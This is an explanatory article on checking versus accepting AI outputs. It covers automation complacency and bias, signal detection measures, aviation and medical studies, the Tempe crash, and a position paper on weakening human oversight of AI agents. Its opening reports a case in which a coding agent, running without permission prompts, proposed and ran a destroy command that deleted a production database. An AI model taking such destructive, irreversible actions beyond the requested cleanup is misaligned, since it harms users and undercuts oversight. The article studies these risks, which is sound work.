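# Checking or accepting AI outputs: effects on long-run dependence and human oversight

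## What it means to check, to accept and to depend

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system can check its output before they act on it, or accept it without checking. Research on this choice began before chatbots, with people who supervised automated controls in aircraft and power plants. It now also covers doctors who read scans with the help of software, office workers who ask a chatbot for a draft, and programmers who hand work to an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands. Many researchers worry that people who stop checking will miss errors and eventually lose the ability to find them. But nobody checks everything, because checking takes time and most of what a good system produces is right. For the same reasons, it isn't clear that people should check everything.

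On the evening of February 26, 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a record of what already exists. Grigorev had left that record on his old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of things he already had. He told the agent to remove the duplicates and went to fetch the record. Partway through the cleanup, the agent wrote that it would switch to the command "terraform destroy". It said that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources.

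Grigorev let the agent run a destroy command that "looked logical", as he later wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata. He had not noticed the agent unpacking an old record that described the live platform for his online courses. The command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see. According to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview page on the site of the software vendor Rootly, the agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission, and Grigorev approved the command himself.

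This may have been the predictable result of a habit rather than bad luck on a late evening. If someone accepts an agent's actions for months because they are nearly always fine, will he notice the one that isn't? Could he still do the work alone? Should anyone count his approval as oversight?

### Verification, overreliance and underreliance

Verification, or checking, means comparing an AI output with evidence or reasoning from outside that output before acting on it. Grigorev read the agent's explanation and thought about it, but this was not verification because the explanation was part of the output, though it was sound as a general statement about Terraform. Terraform can produce a plan that lists what it will delete before it deletes anything, and that list would have included the production database. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

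Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output when checking it, or relying on one's own judgment, would have done better. A person who accepts a wrong answer that no available check would have exposed has missed an error but has not overrelied. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a user as over-reliant when they follow AI advice on a problem they would solve more effectively alone. Research on automation uses two narrower terms. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less than its chance of failure warrants, and automation bias is letting an aid's advice replace one's own search for evidence.

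Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an output that is right. Grigorev also did this when the agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure apart from the course platform's and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Separate setups would probably have kept the destroy command from reaching the course platform. He did catch an error that evening, when he saw a long list of new resources where there should have been none and stopped the agent before it finished.

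### Four outcomes and a thousand outputs

An output is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Correct acceptance | Missed error (overreliance, if checking or the person's own judgment would have done better) |
| **Person rejects** | False alarm (underreliance) | Detected error |

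Two numbers summarize how well someone reviews. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects.

Now take 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers who each accept 970.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 30 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
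| Right outputs rejected | 0 of 950 | 28 of 950 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2.9% |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 48 |

Reviewer A catches most of the errors, while Reviewer B catches almost none, about as many as someone would catch by rejecting 30 outputs at random (one or two on average). B makes the right call on 924 outputs, fewer than the 950 that a person would get right by accepting everything unread. The acceptance rate limits how many errors a reviewer can catch, since nobody who rejects 30 outputs can catch more than 30 errors, but it doesn't show how many the reviewer actually catches within that limit.

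This matters because organizations can easily count acceptances. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, tells firms to analyze how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and to flag reviewers who routinely agree. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), calls for a log of overrides with reasons. Near-total agreement justifies a closer look, and the recorded reasons may help. But the counts alone would be identical for A and B. Trends are also hard to interpret. If acceptance climbs from 95% to 99%, the reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or the system may now make 10 errors in 1,000 outputs instead of 50, in which case a perfect reviewer would accept exactly 99%.

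Measuring detection requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Hunter and colleagues propose planting errors in an exercise called a reliance drill. In their example, a hidden instruction makes a chatbot give a wrong answer to a question about a heart sound, with a short, convincing explanation, and the drill tests whether the user rejects it. This measures only how well people catch the kind of error that was planted, which may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a system makes on its own.

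Detection alone is a poor target as well, because anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, handle this with signal detection theory. It separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting (the criterion). With detection rate H and false-alarm rate F,

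sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. With the usual small correction for rates of exactly zero, A's sensitivity is about 3.5 and B's about 0.2. Their criteria are close, at roughly 1.5 and 1.8. Both are reluctant to reject, and only A can tell the difference.

The same theory supports accepting most outputs when errors are rare. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and catching an error is as valuable as accepting a correct output. If 50 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer should reject one only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one (950 divided by 50). If 5 in 1,000 are wrong, the threshold rises to 199. The threshold falls when misses matter more. If they matter 19 times as much, it drops to 1 in the first case. Using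 a related model, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that a general tendency to accept AI outputs improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

Experiments show why the two quantities should be kept separate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants took advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. As the interface showed more detail and explanation, the share of advice they handled appropriately rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but they got no better at telling right advice from wrong. A participant who followed every piece of advice would have scored 75%, so people can improve on this measure just by agreeing more. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement scores don't show whether a design has changed people's threshold for accepting evidence.

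Agreement is also a flawed measure of reliance because a person can agree with an AI without relying on it. If a doctor already thinks a scan shows bleeding and the software marks the same spot, her agreement doesn't show that she relied on it. Many experiments therefore collect a person's first answer before showing the AI's advice. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out, they then count only the cases where the two conflict and one of them is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used a similar measure with teams answering questions. Wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct, while teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice. Underreliance was the more common error in that study.

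### Trust, reliance and dependence

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help, whereas reliance is the act of using its output. Trust is a poor measure of reliance, though people often use it as one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) observes that somebody may distrust a system and have to use it anyway.

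*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users. It found no detectable link between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they said they double-checked before acting (a correlation of .01, with a 95% interval from −.15 to +.17). Two-thirds said they did double-check. Because the survey used single questions about people's own habits, it could have missed a weak link, and respondents may have overstated how much they check. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that users who trust chatbots are the ones who don't check.

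Dependence is a lasting state in which a person or organization does markedly worse without an AI system than they did before adopting it, or than they could do with practice. The comparison with practice covers people who learned a job with AI from the start and so have no earlier performance to compare against. Dependence can come from deskilling, which is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, or from never acquiring the skill.

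Heavy use alone does not establish dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, uses a rubric that excludes even very long sessions on complex tasks unless there is other evidence of dependency. Feeling dependent does not establish it either, though the feeling may be a symptom. One young adult quoted in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reported feeling "almost helpless" at times without a chatbot, while insisting that, logically, they could still learn new things alone. Finding out which is true requires taking the chatbot away and measuring what the person can do. Peh and colleagues borrow an older distinction between effects *with* a technology (what person and tool achieve together) and effects *of* it (what the person can do afterwards without it). A person can achieve more with the tool while becoming less able to work without it.

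Overreliance and dependence can each occur without the other. A first-time user who accepts one false answer has overrelied without becoming dependent. A programmer who tests every line an agent writes, but could no longer write the program, depends on the agent without accepting its mistakes. It is debatable whether the programmer's dependence is bad. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that losing speed at mental arithmetic by using calculators is a lesser concern, since calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They think language models differ because they affect broad skills, such as critical reasoning and judgment, and are not yet reliably correct in tasks that use those skills. Only the concern about reliability weakens as models improve.

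### When a reviewer counts as oversight

Human oversight is the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, stop or override an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Its worked example is software that marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. A radiologist reads the scan and the marks, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance over time. Each of them needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it.

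Regulators use similar language. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires involvement to be active rather than a "token gesture", and UK law treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. On this view, Reviewer B, who rejects 30 outputs but catches only two errors, is a problem despite appearing active.

### A chain from reliability to weak approvals

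Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, connect these ideas into a single worry. In outline it runs:

1. An AI system becomes reliable enough that checks rarely turn anything up.
2. Its users check less.
3. They get less practice, both at checking and at the work itself.
4. Their verification capacity falls, meaning their ability to detect a given kind of error without an automated checker.
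5. Their approvals say less about quality, and developers who train or judge systems by those approvals learn the wrong lesson.

Some anecdotal evidence supports the early part. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says colleagues have become so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". The steps may also reinforce one another. In the model of *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), small early differences in skill or reliance can grow into quite different long-run outcomes.

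But any step in this chain may not happen, and even if every step does, harm need not increase. If a system's errors fall from 50 to 10 in 1,000 while its reviewer goes from catching 60% of them to catching none, the errors that get through fall from 20 to 10. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize partway through a long plan. This difference is a reason to doubt the analogy, but it does not settle how people will behave.

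So each link needs its own evidence. To show that reliability reduces checking, an experimenter has to vary how often a system fails and record what people look at. To show skill loss, an experimenter has to test the same people without AI before and after months of use, ideally against a group that never had it. Most existing studies of reliance can't show skill loss. Raees and Papangelis found 22 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices, who have little skill to lose. Whether lost skill then weakens checking has to be tested separately, because some checks need little skill. Grigorev, for example, had the skill to read a list of things about to be deleted. Weak approvals can mislead developers only if they use those approvals and have no better measure of quality.

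## How monitoring lapses when a machine rarely fails

Pilots and accident investigators worried about complacency long before anyone applied the word to chatbots. In aviation, it meant assuming that all was well and therefore not looking. Automation increased the worry because pilots went from doing a task to watching a machine do it. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues describe automation complacency as the decline in monitoring that often follows this switch, particularly when the machine is highly reliable and the person is only a backup.

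Strictly, such a decline in monitoring is complacency only if the person ends up monitoring less than the machine's chance of failure warrants. A decline is easier to measure than that shortfall, and many experiments count the failures people miss, which is easier still.

### The 1993 experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. When the routine missed one, the participant had to notice and step in.

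For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between those levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating routine caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for people with a constant routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

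The researchers also had people monitor the systems with no other tasks. These people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, and the people who missed them were probably attending to steering and fuel.

The experiment shows that steady automation can draw people's attention away from a task they are able to do. It doesn't show what happens when failures are as rare as they are in a real cockpit, because neither routine failed rarely. The better one missed one malfunction in eight and the worse one missed nearly half, and some of the people who monitored badly had the worse one.

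### When there is only one failure to catch

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave each participant only one failure to find. People who had other tasks missed it more often than people who only had to monitor, and a failure late in the session was harder to catch than an early one.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) describes two studies in which people flew manually while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. The researchers also tested whether participants would catch a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring. People monitored worse as they gained experience with the system, and worse on displays that demanded more thought.

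As reliability rose in these studies, trust rose and monitoring fell. Bailey's 2004 dissertation on the same two studies, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also found that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it were poorer monitors overall. Pyae's survey of chatbot users found no such link, perhaps because it asked people about their checking, while the simulator studies measured monitoring directly. The simulator results don't establish that trust caused the lapses, since reliability could have raised trust and lowered monitoring separately.

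### How attention drifts away

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains complacency mainly by where people direct their attention. In their account, a person with several tasks can't watch everything at once. The manual tasks need a response now, while the automated one seems to be running fine on its own, so the manual tasks get the attention. Usually nothing goes wrong, which seems to confirm that it was fine to leave the automated task alone, and the person looks at it a little less next time. If the person notices a failure, monitoring recovers, at least for a while.

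Operators learn little from experience about the risk of looking away, because failures rarely happen at those moments. In a made-up example, a system fails briefly on one run in 200, at a random moment, and its operator looks away a third of the time. The chance of a failure while the operator is looking away is one in 600 per run, so there is an 85% chance that this never happens in 100 runs. Most operators who behave like this will therefore miss no failures over those runs, just like a colleague who never looked away.

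The loop explains part of the 1993 result quite well. When a routine gets much worse every other ten minutes, people keep seeing that it can fail. The loop is a weaker explanation for the people whose routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions throughout, since there were plenty of failures for them to notice. Perhaps they stopped looking so early that they missed those too.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. If the loop is right, that's because practice with a machine that works, unlike practice that includes failures, gives people more of the experience that made them complacent. Their conclusion also fits the decline with experience that Bailey and Scerbo found.

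In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton offer a rival explanation, that people monitor poorly when they have too little to do. They propose that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little, leaving less attention available if the task suddenly becomes hard. The 1993 experiment counts against this as a general explanation, because only the people with a single task monitored well. But its sessions lasted half an hour, and someone on an uneventful night shift may well suffer from underload, so each explanation could be right for different jobs.

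### Out of the loop

A monitor has to notice a failure and then deal with it. When a person who has stopped actively controlling a system loses track of what it is doing, researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The person lacks situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley, quoted by Bailey and colleagues, defines as perceiving what is going on around you, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next.

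*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a passive monitor would lack a current picture of the plant. Its examples come mainly from control rooms in process industries, with some from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that experienced operators remember the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, such as what the plant is likely to do next and what it will need, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If an automated plant fails and someone has to step in at once, that person must act without this picture.

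Automatic control can make matters worse by hiding the problem. If something in the plant starts to drift, the controller compensates, and the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer keep up. The operator then takes over a plant that is already out of control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully as people do.

She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of the expected result. Designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. They install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then ask a person to make sure that it decides well. If the computer weighs more factors, and faster, than anyone could, nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge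 whether the results look acceptable. And if human judgment wasn't good enough to make those decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve them. She called this "an impossible task". Operators' skills also fade without use, so they may need the most training on the systems that least often require them to intervene.

Several obvious remedies have the same difficulty. An alarm can detect rare events, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A screen can show the values the plant should have, but a computer that has those values could compare them with the actual readings itself.

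Another way to keep people alert might be to make the machine fail more often, and the 1993 figures give this idea some support. If the 33% detection rate applies to the routine with 88% reliability, the machine and the person together missed about 8% of malfunctions. With the alternating routine, which was less reliable on average, they missed only about 5%. Bainbridge, however, thought that deliberately causing more failures would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. She cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, since the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

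Bainbridge goes too far when she says it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities. She bases this on vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Those studies support breaks and alarms, but they don't show that a person will miss every rare failure, and some participants in the single-failure experiments did catch the failure. She also concedes that people in manual control may be just as poor at noticing changes in readings they don't use for their task, so some of what looks like an effect of automation is an ordinary limit on attention.

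### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber expected the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and the automated driving system, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, and take over in an emergency.

A camera in the car had filmed her, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could see where she had been looking. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. She looked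 down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

The NTSB also worked out that, allowing for the curve in the road and the street lighting, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to spot the woman and start to react. That would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. So there is good evidence that the operator wasn't monitoring and that monitoring would probably have helped.

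It is much less certain that the automation's good record caused her to stop monitoring. The agency described her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", but this applies a general finding to a single person. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her every opportunity to become complacent but doesn't show that she did. Better evidence would be something like video of her first runs, to see whether she glanced at the road less often as the uneventful trips accumulated. She might have watched television on any dull job. Whatever the cause, her behaviour was complacency on the strict definition, because she was monitoring less than the car's chance of failure warranted. The car was an experimental system that its developers expected to fail at times.

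The operator's inattention was one of several failures. The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movements. It could not anticipate that a pedestrian would cross between junctions. Once it recognized the emergency, it delayed braking for a second, partly to give the operator time to take over. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed the sensors worked ideally, this braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

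The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign blame when it names a probable cause, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages.

The human-factors writer Marc Green disputes this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine runs, and that "automation complacency" is folk psychology that blames the operator's state of mind. "Inevitable" is too strong. A loss of vigilance would explain why someone watching the road failed to see a pedestrian, but it is a poor explanation for turning on a television show. Green argues more convincingly that if such lapses are predictable, a company that makes an operator its last line of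 defense should plan for them. The investigators largely agreed, finding that Uber had not adequately recognized the risk of complacency or developed effective countermeasures.

### What a missed failure can show

Tempe is unusual because a camera recorded the lapse itself. More often, the only evidence is that a person missed a failure. Blaming complacency can then become circular, because the miss is also the evidence that the person was complacent. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, made this objection to much of the experimental work. Even someone who monitors as well as possible will miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once. They argued that researchers should call someone complacent only after showing that the person looked less often than they should have.

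A single missed warning is weak evidence of how often someone checks a machine. If a warning light stays on for ten seconds, a person who glances at it every 20 seconds will catch half of the warnings, and a person who glances at it once a minute will catch one in six. The second person is only 1.7 times as likely as the first to miss any given warning (5/6 against 1/2). An eye tracker would distinguish them within half an hour, by recording about 90 glances from the first and 30 from the second. Experiments with a single failure yield only one hit or miss per person, so they can compare groups but provide little information about any individual.

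People also miss failures for reasons unrelated to how often they look. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the manufacturer had never told the pilots about pushed the nose down. More diligent monitoring could hardly have made up for that. Hollnagel and Dekker object more broadly to their field's habit of treating people as unreliable components. In their view, people's ability to vary what they do keeps imperfectly designed systems working. They may be right, but this leaves open what happens when people have stopped looking. Their concern is compatible with concern about lapses in monitoring, and it is a reason to find out what a person could have known before calling them complacent.

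Some studies do measure monitoring independently of missed failures. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid, and eye tracking showed that they had looked at the radar display less. This is stronger evidence than a missed failure alone, and it comes from professionals rather than students. Still, it shows only that the controllers looked less, not that they looked too little. Judging that also requires knowing how often the aid fails and how much harm a miss does, since looking less is the best policy under some conditions.

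Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention too, as two fatal crashes in 2024 showed. Both involved Ford cars in BlueCruise, a hands-free driving mode that uses a camera to track the driver's eyes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) identifies overreliance on the automation as a factor in both, alongside substance use, speeding and probable phone use in one of them. Ford's system timed how long a driver looked away from the road, but a brief glance back reset the timer. It also couldn't distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held up in front of it. Gaze records are therefore more reliable evidence of inattention than of attention.

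## How people follow wrong advice from decision aids

A self-driving car acts by itself, and its operator can fail simply by not watching. A decision aid, such as an alert, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis, leaves the action to a person, so a wrong suggestion does no harm until someone acts on it. This is less of a safeguard than it might seem, because people often follow wrong suggestions, sometimes with contrary evidence on the same screen.

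Automation bias, in which people let advice replace their own search for evidence, produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug because no alert appeared. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice that other available evidence contradicts, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alert. Omission errors closely resemble the missed failures studied in complacency research, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains both partly by where people direct their attention. Commission errors are more puzzling because the aid has just drawn the person's attention to the thing they get wrong.

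### An experiment with perfect gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a task with and without an aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target in a simple flight simulator while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

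Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the full design. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also obeyed 65% of its false instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six.

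Participants thought the aid was fallible. When asked afterwards, they estimated on average that it had announced about 81% of events, but it had announced 94%. They underrated the aid, yet still followed it when a glance at a gauge would have shown it was wrong.

The students had little at stake, but the same research group also tested professional pilots, in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that when the cockpit's alerting system falsely warned of an engine fire, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them that they could check five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

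The pilots' actions did not match the policy they themselves endorsed, though one could defend them because hesitating over a real fire may be worse than losing a healthy engine. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in modern cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) report that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

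### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Medical experiments have found the same two errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine simulated patients each. Every case came with a list of medicines, one of which was harmful for that patient. The software gave no alerts in a third of the cases, correctly flagged the harmful medicine in another third, and in the rest missed it and raised a false alert about a safe one. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference and were told always to double-check alerts against it.

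| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the harmful medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The column without alerts makes this study useful because it shows how many of the errors the software added. Students working alone missed nearly half of the harmful medicines. They missed 77.8% when the software failed to warn them, so the missing alerts added about 29 percentage points. When the software gave false alerts, it caused nearly all of the resulting errors.

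In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorizing breast imaging findings. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
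|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Beginners got 80% of cases right when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, but that gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Nobody knows how these readers would have rated the images alone. If they would have got 60% right, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

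A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the last 40 images, or 70%. By the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of those images right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The first two groups would have done better to copy, because they also made mistakes on about a fifth of the images with correct suggestions. The five very experienced readers did only slightly better than copying would have.

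These percentages probably don't describe an ordinary clinic. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, the readers were responding to a simulated system, and their first ten images served to establish its credibility. A system that was wrong on 30% of images would also be hard to sell. Some of the missing comparison comes from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, described in another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Wrong AI advice made their accuracy significantly lower than when they worked unaided. According to the review, correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely, but this presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't grow tenfold.

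In evidence closer to everyday care, clinicians followed wrong advice much less often than the mammogram readers did. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly diagnosed as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. The rate may be lower simply because a wrong rhythm is easier to recognize than a wrong BI-RADS category.

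*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* summarizes the wider literature on clinical decision support as showing that automation bias occurs both in experiments and in practice, and is more likely under high workload, complex tasks and time pressure. Lyell and colleagues, however, found that neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a detectable difference to automation bias among their students.

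The evidence on experience is also mixed. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 randomized simulation in breast imaging, more training had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), far larger than the effect of experience among the mammogram readers. But the size of the effect is very uncertain because only 20 residents took part, and they judged written descriptions rather than images.

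### Officials who followed a score selectively

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study how workers respond to wrong risk scores, which could not ethically be done as an experiment. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or maltreatment to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from administrative records. Some inputs were wrong, so the workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

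The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. They investigated only 66% of the cases with this label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the software had understated, and about 30% of the others. They still took the tool into account. For cases with a high recalculated risk, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

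This is good evidence that people don't blindly follow whatever a computer displays, but weaker evidence that the workers spotted errors. A worker who heard something alarming on the phone would investigate even if the score didn't look wrong, and the recalculated score is partly based on family history that the worker could also look up. The displayed scores were usually right or nearly right, so the workers had few chances to be badly misled. Outside the highest-risk group, they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

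De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the hotline workers did well because they still had the call and the original records, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The students in the flight simulator also had independent evidence in view, so having it can't be enough. The hotline workers were also in the habit of using it. New workers who start with the score might not develop that habit.

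Selective use of advice isn't always an improvement. In the experiments of *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The two groups followed it about equally, which the paper reports as no evidence of automation bias. But both groups could have been following it too readily. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group.

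A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this stereotyping. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually careful.

### Why people follow the aid

People may follow wrong advice for at least three reasons. They may stop searching once they have advice. They may search but interpret what they find in light of the advice, which is called anchoring when a suggestion seen first pulls later judgments towards it. Or they may feel that the machine has taken over some of the responsibility. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the label "over-reliance" hides such differences, and that training or new procedures won't address all of the causes.

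Skitka tried to separate failing to look at the evidence from looking at it and then discounting it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. Skitka gave them both readings and told them how reliable each source was. The students generally chose the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01, so they did not discount the gauges in favor of the computer overall. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator arose mostly because students never looked at the gauges.

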